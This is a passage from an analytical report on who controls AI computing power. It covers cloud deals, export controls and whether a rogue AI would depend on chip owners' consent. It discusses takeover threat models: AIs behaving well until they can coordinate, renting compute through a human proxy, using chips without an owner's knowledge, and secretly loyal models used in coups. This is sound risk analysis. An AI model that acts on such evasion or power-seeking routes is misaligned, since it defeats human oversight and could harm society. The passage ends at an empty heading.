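| Anthropic | Microsoft | November 2025 | $30 billion |
| Anthropic | Amazon | April 2026 | More than $100 billion over ten years |

SpaceX has also begun renting out its data centres. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic now uses Colossus 1, although SpaceX's own AI division competes with Anthropic.

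Most of the exit terms are secret. CoreWeave has told investors that it mainly sells capacity under "take-or-pay" contracts, which require customers to pay for capacity whether or not they use it. When the cloud company Nebius agreed in 2025 to supply Microsoft with $17.4 billion of computing, it disclosed that Microsoft could cancel capacity that arrived late. Terms like these concern unpaid bills and missed deadlines, and reveal little about when an owner may cut off a developer that pays on time.

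Using several suppliers limits the damage any one of them can do. But a developer as large as OpenAI could not quickly replace all of them. At the end of 2025, only Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta owned more computing power than OpenAI was using, and most of theirs was already in use.

Microsoft and OpenAI depend on each other. In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its contracted future revenue from commercial customers. Microsoft could turn off OpenAI's servers far more quickly than it could replace that revenue.

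Both developers have reportedly considered owning more of their hardware, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Owning chips would remove the cloud company's veto, but Anthropic would still need someone to make the chips, house them and supply the power.

### Why governments regulate chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the standard argument for regulating AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They gave four reasons why computing is easier to control than data or software:

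- It is detectable, because large data centres take up space and use a lot of power.
- It is excludable, because a supplier can keep a physical chip from a customer.
- It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and the operations they perform.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, so regulators have to deal with only a few companies.

The first three properties are all weaker in software. Once someone has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. Sastry and colleagues also warned that controls on computing could invade privacy and concentrate power, and that they would work less well as dangerous uses came to require less computing.

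Experience since then supports most of the argument. Cottier and Bye could estimate the size of a Chinese data centre from photographs of its roof. But individual chips are much harder to track after a sale. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

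Export controls are the most developed form of regulation. The United States restricted exports of all advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, and in April 2025 the US began requiring a licence for that too. The US lifted the H20 restrictions in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, so either government can block a sale.

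The US later opened the way for exports of the stronger H200. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that exporters must show that the sales won't reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. Exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Those chips would also more than double the 1.9 million H100-equivalents China had at the end of 2025.

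The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location, but it had not become law by early 2026. Nvidia has developed software that lets data-centre operators see where their chips are, but it is optional, and a smuggler would have little reason to install it.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models, but it had not finalised the rule two years later. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US can't enforce its existing chip rules without some form of customer check. As of April 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, subject to limits on how they used them and checks against sanctions lists. The House of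 Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to this kind of remote access.

Some laws use training compute to determine which developers need closer supervision. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26. These laws give governments information about large models but don't let a regulator turn off the chips.

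### What happened when owners refused?

A cloud company can cut off a customer quickly, as Amazon did with Parler, a social network popular with the American right. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon said it would suspend Parler's account the following night. It cited 98 posts that encouraged violence and said Parler had failed to police such material.

Parler sued, arguing that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. Amazon replied that the contract allowed it to suspend a customer immediately for breaking the rules, and a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler found another host and returned on 15 February, after about five weeks offline.

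Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli military unit went differently because the customer had time to move its data. In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. By then, according to The Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the data, as much as 8,000 terabytes, and planned to transfer it to Amazon. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued.

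Customers can sometimes get a refusal reversed. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft has a large stake, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara switched to an Indian email provider and went to court in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services within about a week.

AI developers can also refuse customers by cutting off access to their models. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf, which makes coding software, said it had received less than five days' notice. It bought some access through other companies and encouraged its users to try Google's Gemini. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted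 to reserve it for lasting partners.

All four customers found at least a partial substitute, but none needed nearly as much computing as a leading AI developer uses. Parler ran on ordinary servers, which many companies rent out. A developer that lost a million H100-equivalents during a shortage would be looking for more chips than Oracle owned outside its existing commitments. These cases were also open disputes in which the owner knew what the customer was doing, though Microsoft had learned about Unit 8200's recordings from journalists.

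### Computing outside the chain

Some computing is hard for any of these companies to withdraw, because it already belongs to other people. Consumer graphics cards are the largest source. Nvidia says that more than 100 million people use its RTX cards. A mid-range RTX card does about 10^14 8-bit operations per second, a twentieth of an H100's maximum, so 100 million of them come to roughly:

100 million × 0.05 = 5 million H100-equivalents

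Consumer gaming cards together match the computing power Google held at the end of 2025. Added to the 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, they would make up about a fifth of the total. If the average card were half or twice as fast as assumed, their share would be 11% or 33%. That share is probably falling, since the stock of AI chips has been growing much faster than the stock of gaming cards.

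These cards are far less useful for running large models than their share suggests. Many have only 8 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about 100 of them just to hold the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If 100 homes each held one slice of the model, and each needed 20 milliseconds to pass its results to the next, every token would take two seconds. The network could serve many sessions at once, but each would be about 40 times slower than even the 20-tokens-per-second target in AA-AgentPerf. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes can run a model of up to about 40 billion parameters by itself, and most people who use such cards for AI will do better with a model of that size.

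Older AI chips have more memory and faster links. Judging by recent growth rates, chips more than two years old made up about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. Most still belong to large companies, so only those that their owners have sold are outside the chain, and nobody has a good count of them.

Smuggled chips are a smaller share, around 3% of the world's total at the end of 2025, but many of them sit in proper servers. Epoch AI's 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and trade records point to other routes. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024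 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Nvidia measured 1.4 DeepSeek agents per H200 chip. At that rate, 660,000 H100-equivalents could run about 900,000 agents. The true number could be higher, because many of the smuggled chips are newer models that serve more agents for the same arithmetic speed. The chips' Chinese owners and the Chinese government can switch them off. American suppliers can't, though they can refuse to provide repairs and official support.

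Open-weight models make this hardware more useful because its owners don't need a developer's permission to run them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trails the closed ones by six or seven months in cyber skills. In a controlled test that Stewart describes, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, $1,000 would pay for about 330 chip-hours, or less than two days on an eight-chip server. Refusing someone a data centre would do little to prevent a job that small.

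## Does scarce computing make an AI depend on the owners' consent?

Scarce computing makes an AI depend on the consent of some owner, but not of any particular one, and an owner can rent out chips without knowing how they will be used. An AI would find it much harder to do without people altogether, because chips need power, repairs and eventually replacements, and the industries that supply these still depend on human labour.

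### The dependence argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI needs many running copies of itself to have much power in the world.
2. Every copy needs accelerators and electricity.
3. Nearly all accelerators have owners who can notice what runs on them and stop it.
4. The AI can't make its own accelerators any time soon.
5. It therefore has to keep the owners willing.

Grace expects an AI's power to depend, like a person's, on its place in society, including whether people employ it, pay it and listen to it. People may choose to allow it very little power. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, points out that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. The blog post *The Silicon Leash* makes the argument most directly, predicting that even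 a superintelligent AI would depend on the human-run chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years.

Karnofsky argues the opposite on Cold Takes. He agrees that people could unplug the servers and that this would hinder hostile AIs. But he thinks a large population of them could probably find a way to stay safe from shutdown, and could then gather enough resources to overpower humanity.

Nobody disputes that copies need chips and electricity, but the other premises can all be challenged. The conclusion is also ambiguous because "the owners" could mean every owner or just enough of them to supply the chips, and the premises support only the second reading.

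### How owners differ from followers

An ambitious person needs followers to do the work, but an AI's copies do it themselves. The owners only supply the machines, much as a landlord can rent an office to a political party without supporting the party or knowing much about it.

| | A person's followers | An AI's compute owners |
|---|---|---|
| How many could refuse | Often thousands | A few large companies and many small ones |
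| What one refusal costs | One worker | Up to thousands of copies |
| What they know about the plan | At least their own part in it | Perhaps only who pays the bill |
| How to replace them | Recruit and train new people | Move the model to another data centre |

Employees are a better safeguard against a bad plan than data-centre owners because there are far more of them. If 100,000 employees each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling a journalist, about 100 would do so. With ten owners and the same odds, there would be about a 1% chance that at least one would. These odds are invented, and data centres have staff of their own, but replacing employees with AI copies removes many people who might object.

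Owners are a better safeguard than followers once somebody has noticed a problem. They can stop thousands of copies within minutes, which no follower can do. Withholding chips is also more reliable than withholding pay, because copies can't run without chips and a devoted follower may work unpaid.

### How many copies would be enough?

Karnofsky estimates that there could be several hundred million copies, which would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He argues that this many AIs would be dangerous even if each were only about as capable as a skilled person.

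Grace agrees that the total amount of AI labour matters, but treats that amount as an open question. She writes that AIs with a combined capability slightly above von Neumann's probably couldn't take over the world, while AIs with that of a million human civilisations probably could. She adds that most of this labour would go to tasks people had assigned, leaving only some for the AIs' own goals.

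A very small share of the world's hardware could still support a large organisation. The table shows 0.1% of Li and Bye's estimates for chips shipped from 2025 through 2027.

| | Frontier models | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on all the chips | 30 to 170 million | 1.9 billion |
| Agents on 0.1% of the chips | 30,000 to 170,000 | 1.9 million |
| Full-time employees with the same weekly hours as that 0.1% | 140,000 to 700,000 | 8 million |

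OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for its Navier–Stokes proof, so 0.1% of the chips could run between 3 and 17 groups of that size. That would be plenty for research or for running a large business, but not enough to govern a country. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, no current model met the standard for an employee.

The same 0.1% is a lot of hardware for one operation to house. It is about 33,000 GB300s, or 83,000 H100-equivalents, which is roughly the computing power of Huawei's Horinger data centre. The chips would fill about 460 racks and draw up to about 60 megawatts at their rated maximum, excluding cooling. An AI could spread them across many sites, but each site would still have an owner and would still be billed for electricity.

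### Could an AI pay its own rent?

An AI that earns money can pay for computing, so it doesn't need an owner's goodwill. Karnofsky expects AIs that do human-level work to earn enough to buy or rent more hardware, and suggests that people could rent it for them.

Grace doubts that AIs would have any money of their own. People pay employees partly to motivate them, and an AI doesn't need a wage to do the work it was trained for. If its earnings go to its owner and the law doesn't let it hold property, it can't rent anything without a person's help. But it might need only one person to help, and cloud companies often know little about what their customers do.

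Renting enough computing would be expensive but not impossible. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, 83,000 H100-equivalents cost about $2.2 billion a year, or $13,000 to $73,000 for each frontier agent. Li and Bye's revenue estimate implies that the same hardware could produce output worth $13 to $27 billion a year at developers' current prices. An AI that could sell its work at those prices would earn about 6 to 12 times its rent.

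The AI probably couldn't sell much at those prices for long. Anyone else with access to the same model could offer the same work more cheaply, until the price fell close to the cost of the chips. How fast the AI could grow depends heavily on its profit. Suppose it starts with ten agents, pays rent monthly and spends all its profit on more capacity. If it earns twice its rent, it will have more than 100,000 agents after 14 months. If it earns only 10% more than its rent, reaching 100,000 will take about eight years.

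An AI that rents its computing still depends on the owners' consent. Every month, it needs the owners to renew the rental and its customers to keep buying, and either group can stop if the AI's activities alarm them.

### Would one refusal bind the other owners?

If one owner turns an AI away, it can try another. If each of ten owners had a 90% chance of refusing, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one agreed would still be 65%. With 50 owners, it would be more than 99%.

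An AI could ask many different owners for computing power. The 83,000 H100-equivalents in the example above would be less than 2% of what everyone outside China and the five largest owners held at the end of 2025. Most chips are also outside the leading developers' control, so a developer that stopped running its own model could not by itself keep a leaked copy off other owners' hardware.

Competition encourages owners to rent to suspicious customers. An owner who accepts one collects all the rent but bears only part of the risk, which the whole world shares. An owner who refuses may only send the business to a competitor.

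But owners don't decide independently. Public alarm could lead most of them to refuse at once, and a government can order all the owners on its territory to refuse. Because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, the US government could close most of the market. Chips are also scarce, so even a willing owner may have no spare capacity for a new customer.

Owners' refusals are therefore a weak barrier if each owner acts independently. Coordination could make them a strong one, but it requires owners or governments to recognise the problem first.

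### What can the owners see?

An owner can measure how much power a customer's chips draw and how much data moves in and out, but these measurements reveal little about the purpose of the work. Many customers would object if the owner read their files. Microsoft learned what an Israeli intelligence unit was storing on its cloud from journalists rather than from its own monitoring.

Better monitoring would help only if there were something suspicious to see. Karnofsky imagines AIs that wait for a chance to act together. Meanwhile, they mostly behave well and do useful work, so people run more of them. He compares this to the period before a revolution, when people avoid attacks that are sure to fail. He expects some warning signs, but notes that people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly. In that scenario, an owner who inspected every task would find mostly good work until it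 was too late to stop the AIs.

An AI might also use computing power without the owner's permission, in which case it would depend on the owner's ignorance instead of consent.

Owners can certainly stop what runs on their chips, but whether they would notice it in time depends on how well they monitor their customers and how openly the AI acts.

### What if owners hand over control willingly?

Owners may give AI systems authority because it is profitable. Karnofsky expects that, by default, companies will use AIs for high-level decisions and for running vehicles and robots, and armed forces will use them to operate drones. An AI would then not need to seize these systems, because people would have put it in charge of them.

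Grace describes a different route, in which AIs have no property, votes or pay, and most people distrust them. But the AIs are very persuasive, and nobody can stop them from communicating. She sees a constant risk that people will be moved by the AIs' claims to be a suffering minority and willingly hand them power.

Her essay also gives owners a reason to hold back. Employers can't easily tell what an AI's values are or how it will behave in a new situation. Where trust matters, they may prefer a person with good software to an AI that works alone, even if the AI is a little better at the job. This reason weakens as the AI's advantage grows.

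Once a business relies on AI, withdrawing consent can become too expensive for its owner. A company that has replaced its accountants, programmers and managers with AI could still switch off its servers, but that would close the company. The owner and the AI would then depend on each other, and whichever had more to lose from a separation would be in the weaker position. Owners who keep enough people to run the business without AI can still withdraw consent without closing it.

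### Does growth make consent matter less?

A fixed number of agents needs a smaller share of the world's hardware every year, and a smaller share is easier to rent and harder to spot. If capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found, an operation that uses 0.1% of capacity today will need about 0.02% in a year and 0.005% in two. If growth slows to threefold a year, it will need about 0.01% in two years.

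But everyone else's agents multiply too, so growth makes it easier for an AI to keep a foothold without making the AI more powerful relative to the rest of the world. If 100,000 agents work for a rogue AI while 100 million work for companies and governments, including some that look for rogue AIs, the 100,000 may achieve very little.

Keeping AI rare would bring a different danger. If people allowed human-level AI to use only a tiny part of the world's computing power, an AI that got hold of the rest would have few other AIs competing for it. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

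### Would the copies share the same aims?

The number of copies matters much more if they all work together. Karnofsky asks readers to assume, "for some weird reason", that people keep designing AIs that coordinate against humanity, and then works out what would happen. His essay is therefore an argument about what such AIs could do, and provides no evidence that copies will share a goal.

Grace imagines AI systems with many different tasks, such as making Walmart profitable or helping the Democratic Party win an election. Neither of these systems has the goal of controlling everything else. Their tasks can also conflict, since two copies of the same model could work for rival companies, just as two lawyers from the same school can represent opposite sides.

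Copies do share their weights, so if training accidentally gives a model an unwanted tendency, every copy probably has it to some degree. If that tendency leads every copy to pursue the same change in the world, the copies have a reason to cooperate. But if it leads each copy to try to keep itself running, they compete for the same chips, and scarcity makes the competition worse.

Copies that share an aim still have to find one another, agree on a plan and divide the work before they can act together. A hostile group might have to exchange as many messages as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents did, and somebody could notice any one of them.

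We cannot safely assume that all copies share an aim, or that none do. If 1% of the frontier agents in Li and Bye's projection cooperated, they would number 300,000 to 1.7 million, ten times as many as 0.1% of the chips could run. Researchers could learn more by testing whether copies with different instructions cooperate against their users when given the chance.

### Keeping the chips running

The dependence argument is much stronger when applied to the whole industry behind the chips. An AI that had bought, rented or taken every data centre in the world would still need people to run power plants, replace broken parts and make new chips.

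A plan to get rid of humanity would therefore also endanger the AI. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that an AI with long-term goals needs to survive to pursue them. If it killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain, it would risk its own survival. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. One of them reported in Scientific American that this would be very hard, though not impossible.

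An AI might not need the whole supply chain on the first day, because it could use existing chips while it learned to make new ones. To use invented failure rates, if 5% of chips failed each year, half would still work after 13 years, and if 20% failed, half would be gone in about three. Electricity is a more urgent problem, because power plants need fuel, spare parts and maintenance. An AI with a few thousand capable robots and a lot of solar panels might manage on a small scale, but one that relied on the ordinary grid might not last long without human workers.

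Intelligence alone would not quickly solve the manufacturing problem. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* considers what would still slow chipmakers down if AI did all their engineering and planning but had no humanoid robots. ASML makes only about 65 EUV lithography machines a year, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for them.

### How many people and robots would it take?

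No one has a careful estimate of how many workers an AI-run supply chain would need, but *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, offers informed guesses. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guesses that tens of millions of people currently sustain the world's AI systems. She thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, but that all except a few thousand could be robots.

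Lee thinks it would need far more people than that. A robot might do 99% of a miner's job, but somebody has to be at the mine to do the rest. Other people would have to climb telephone poles or move through crawl spaces to connect cables. Because these jobs are spread around the world, a small group in one place couldn't do them all.

Cotra says that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled output every year, and no robot ever wore out, the total would grow like this:

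| Robots needed | Years of production |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 7 |
| 10 million | 10 |
| 100 million | 14 |

Lee would not start counting yet. Today's robots have poor hands, and a robot that has to return to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't much use. Ten million robots that each broke down weekly would need 520 million repairs a year. Cotra thinks the main problem is the robots' poor "brains", which better AI could fix. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* supports her view, arguing that an AI able to do all remote work would already have the skills to operate machinery.

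Robots that build other robots could speed up production. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* mostly leaves this out, because it would matter only once many capable robots existed.

Running the robots would also take far more computing than the 0.1% in the earlier example. If 10 million robots each needed their own frontier agent, they would use 6% to 33% of the capacity in Li and Bye's projection. Smaller models could probably do much of the work, and 10 million DeepSeek V4 Pro agents would need only about 0.5% of that capacity. Even so, a share of the world's chips large enough to support a powerful organisation might be far too small to run an independent industry.

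### When could AI sustain itself?

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. In January 2026, she wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

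In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the path to full automation into three milestones:

- **Adequacy:** machines can produce at least something in an industry without people.
- **Parity:** removing the AIs would slow the industry more than removing all the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would make the industry more productive.

She thinks AI research is close to adequacy, but expects chip and power production to get there later. An AI would no longer strictly need human labour once the whole production chain reached adequacy. It would still have good reason to keep people around until supremacy, because their work would make it better off.

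Lee is cautious because working robots have spread slowly. Six years ago, Starship had small delivery robots that seemed ready to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much of the workers' knowledge is unwritten.

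Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, since chip factories can't keep up with demand. This is a fair objection to the Starship comparison, because delivering lunches was never very profitable. It is a weaker answer to Lee's point about repairs, which would apply to robots in a chip factory as much as anywhere else. Both forecasts depend heavily on personal judgement. Cotra suggests mapping the tasks in the AI supply chain that people still do and tracking how quickly their number falls, which would be better evidence than either forecast.

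### Needing people's work without needing their consent

An AI could need people's labour even if they had no real power to refuse. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Rulers have always depended on farmers for food, but a farmer who objected to the ruler usually couldn't do much about it.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI-directed human labour will come before fully autonomous robot factories, because directing people only requires the AI to think better. Lee can imagine a whole society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. He believes this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

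People's power to stop the AI would depend on how many of them it needed. If it needed tens of millions, it would have to keep a large part of the population willing or afraid, and a mass refusal could bring down the system. Cotra worries about the point at which it needs only thousands or hundreds. A small group of volunteers, or of people acting under threat, could then keep the machines running even if everyone else refused.

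## Do the owners of computing still need other people's cooperation?

The owners of computing still need many people's cooperation. If AI becomes able to do most jobs and keeps obeying whoever runs it, they will need far fewer of the soldiers, officials and employees who can now refuse an order. While chips are scarce, most of this AI labour will belong to the few organisations that own or rent them. Amodei, whose company is one of these organisations, told an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with this concentration of power, which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

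### Replacing the people who can refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this need spreads power through society and that advanced AI could remove it. The report describes three dangers:

- Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them.
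- Someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person. The model might pass an army's safety tests and later help that person seize power.
- A few people could keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves.

The first danger can arise before anyone plans a coup. In one scenario, an army buys robots during a crisis, and the developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. A plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Building a private army today takes so many people and so long that somebody would almost certainly notice, but a plotter with AI workers would have fewer people to keep quiet.

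These dangers depend on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking. Forethought described such AI in 2025 as far beyond the systems of the time. The first two dangers also require governments and armies to use AI in important roles. Owning chips isn't enough. A cloud company may not have the best model, while a head of state may own no chips but can give orders to the companies that do. Forethought is most concerned about the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

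Replacing people with AI also removes the people who could check the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to control it. A cautious plotter might therefore keep some human staff, any of whom could expose the plot or refuse to help.

### Institutions that stop needing people

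*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without a coup. People influence institutions directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because institutions can't function without their work. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate and listen to them.

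AI could weaken people's influence through a series of ordinary decisions. Companies that keep people in charge would lose business to companies that let AI make decisions faster. Income would then shift from wages to profits, and governments would come to rely on taxing those profits, which would give them less reason to listen to citizens. The companies would also have more money to influence laws and public opinion.

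Giving everyone an income would help people pay their bills, but it might not restore their influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then rely on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

Their argument requires AI to outcompete people in almost every role, and people's losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture to reinforce one another. It doesn't require a sudden leap in AI or anyone seeking power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Shortages of memory, power or money could interrupt that progress, though a delay wouldn't necessarily change the outcome.

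*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power doesn't by itself mean permanent disempowerment, and that one would also have to explain why the available ways of correcting it fail. Kulveit and colleagues partly explain this by arguing that companies, governments and culture can each weaken the others' checks, but their argument doesn't establish how likely correction is to fail.

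### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get most of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use these states to predict what might happen if AI did most of the work. They argue that powerful organisations invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits, or because people can affect who holds power. Oil weakens the first reason, and AI that replaces labour could weaken both. An earlier version of one of their essays, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, makes clear that the capital replacing labour includes data centres.

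Oil money has affected countries very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that autocrats facing a credible threat of revolt were more likely to build welfare states. Norway did well instead because it already had a stable democracy and little corruption when it found oil.

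Resource wealth doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Drago and Laine expect revolt to become less of a threat because rulers could use AI to spot opponents early and operate armed drones. They therefore think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the same outcome with AI. Their prediction also assumes that AI and robots replace people throughout the economy, the army and government, and that a few organisations control them. Oil states still need people to run the wells and staff the army, so they are only a partial guide.

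These three works shouldn't count as independent evidence, because Kulveit and colleagues also rely on the example of oil states, and Forethought cites Drago's earlier writing.

### AI workers beside real workforces

The table compares three large workforces with Li and Bye's estimate of how much work frontier models could do on the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027. They estimate that the models could supply as many working hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The staff numbers are rounded from figures published by Walmart, the US Office of Personnel Management and the US Defense Department.

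| Workforce | People | Share of the chips needed for the same hours | Jobs that need a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, worldwide | 2.1 million | 0.3% to 1.5% | Stocking shelves, driving, warehouse work |
| US federal civilian staff, 2024 | 2.3 million | 0.3% to 1.6% | Nursing, airport screening, guarding prisons |
| US active-duty military, 2024 | 1.3 million | 0.2% to 0.9% | Infantry, ships' crews, aircraft repair |

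These workforces total 5.7 million people. A developer with OpenAI's 8.5% share of the world's chips, using 44% of its chips for inference, could supply as many hours of work as about 5 to 27 million full-time employees, though this estimate doesn't account for differences in ability.

Forethought projects much larger numbers for 2030. It estimates that AI companies could afford to run 1 million to 10 billion copies if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain. Each copy would work almost five times as many hours as a person, so a single AI project could control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers. By comparison, about 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. The range is wide because Carlsmith is uncertain about the brain's computing power. His central figure would give roughly 500 million workers. At the bottom of the range, AI would supply fewer workers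 than there are in the three workforces in the table.

More copies of a model can't do the jobs in the last column. A data centre can do the work of analysts, lawyers and planners, but it can't stock a shelf or guard a prison without robots. Most of Walmart's staff do physical work. An owner with plenty of AI but few robots would therefore still need soldiers and police, who could refuse orders.

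AI office workers could still increase a government's power over its people. Governments often lack the staff to fully use their legal powers. Forethought warns that cheap AI labour could let a leader watch far more people and enforce minor laws against opponents. The leader would still need police to make arrests, but might need fewer investigators and prosecutors, who can also refuse to cooperate.

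### Suppliers, customers and courts

Compute owners depend on chipmakers, power companies, technicians, customers and governments. But most of their suppliers are companies whose leaders may also come to need fewer employees. An owner who now depends on millions of people could end up depending on the heads of a few dozen organisations. Drago and Laine expect landlords and energy companies to prosper in such an economy, while cafes and other businesses that serve ordinary people lose their customers.

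A chip shortage gives suppliers more power over new deliveries, because an owner they turn away can't easily buy elsewhere. It also protects owners who already have chips, since their rivals can't catch up. If chips become plentiful, suppliers lose some of that power and the owners' customers gain some, because owners have to compete for their business. That will help ordinary people only while they have money to spend. Power companies can cut off a data centre whether chips are scarce or plentiful.

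Courts can order an owner to stop, but they need others to enforce the order. If the enforcers are AI systems that obey only the head of state, the order may have no effect on the head of state or a favoured company. Forethought therefore wants governments to require AI systems to follow the law, and to prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup.

### Rival owners

Several companies own large numbers of chips, so it would be hard for one to dominate the rest. Rivals with similarly capable AI can also check one another's systems. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers and warns against merging AI development into a single national project without strong safeguards.

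Scarce chips keep the number of rivals small and make it harder for a newcomer to catch up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that leading companies or countries could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet used. If chips are plentiful, more companies can compete, and today's owners may lose their lead. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position.

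Competition between owners doesn't protect their employees, because each owner has a reason to replace staff before a competitor does. Competition may prevent one person from ruling everyone but still leave most people with little influence.

### Staff during the transition

Owners will depend on their staff until AI can do the staff's work. Until then, staff can demand safeguards, and they can have a great deal of power when they act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within a week. Employees could have used the same threat to restrain a leader.

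Scarce computing should make the transition longer for most workers. An owner with too few chips will use them where they earn the most, so people will keep many other jobs. Scarcity protects the staff of AI companies much less. Less than 0.01% of the chips in the table's estimate could supply as many hours of work as the leading developers' roughly 10,000 employees. Their work is also mostly digital and very valuable, so owners have a strong reason to automate it first. Forethought recommends that employees keep their influence over AI development even after AI can do their jobs, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

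Soldiers may keep their jobs longer because their work is physical, but armies will also want machines that react faster than people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer's warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. The paper asks whether military AI could allow the same kind of disobedience, and suggests that each country might be safer if it insisted that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons.

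If chips and robots are both plentiful, this period could be short. Staff would have to win lasting rules quickly, while owners still needed their cooperation.

### Spreading access to computing

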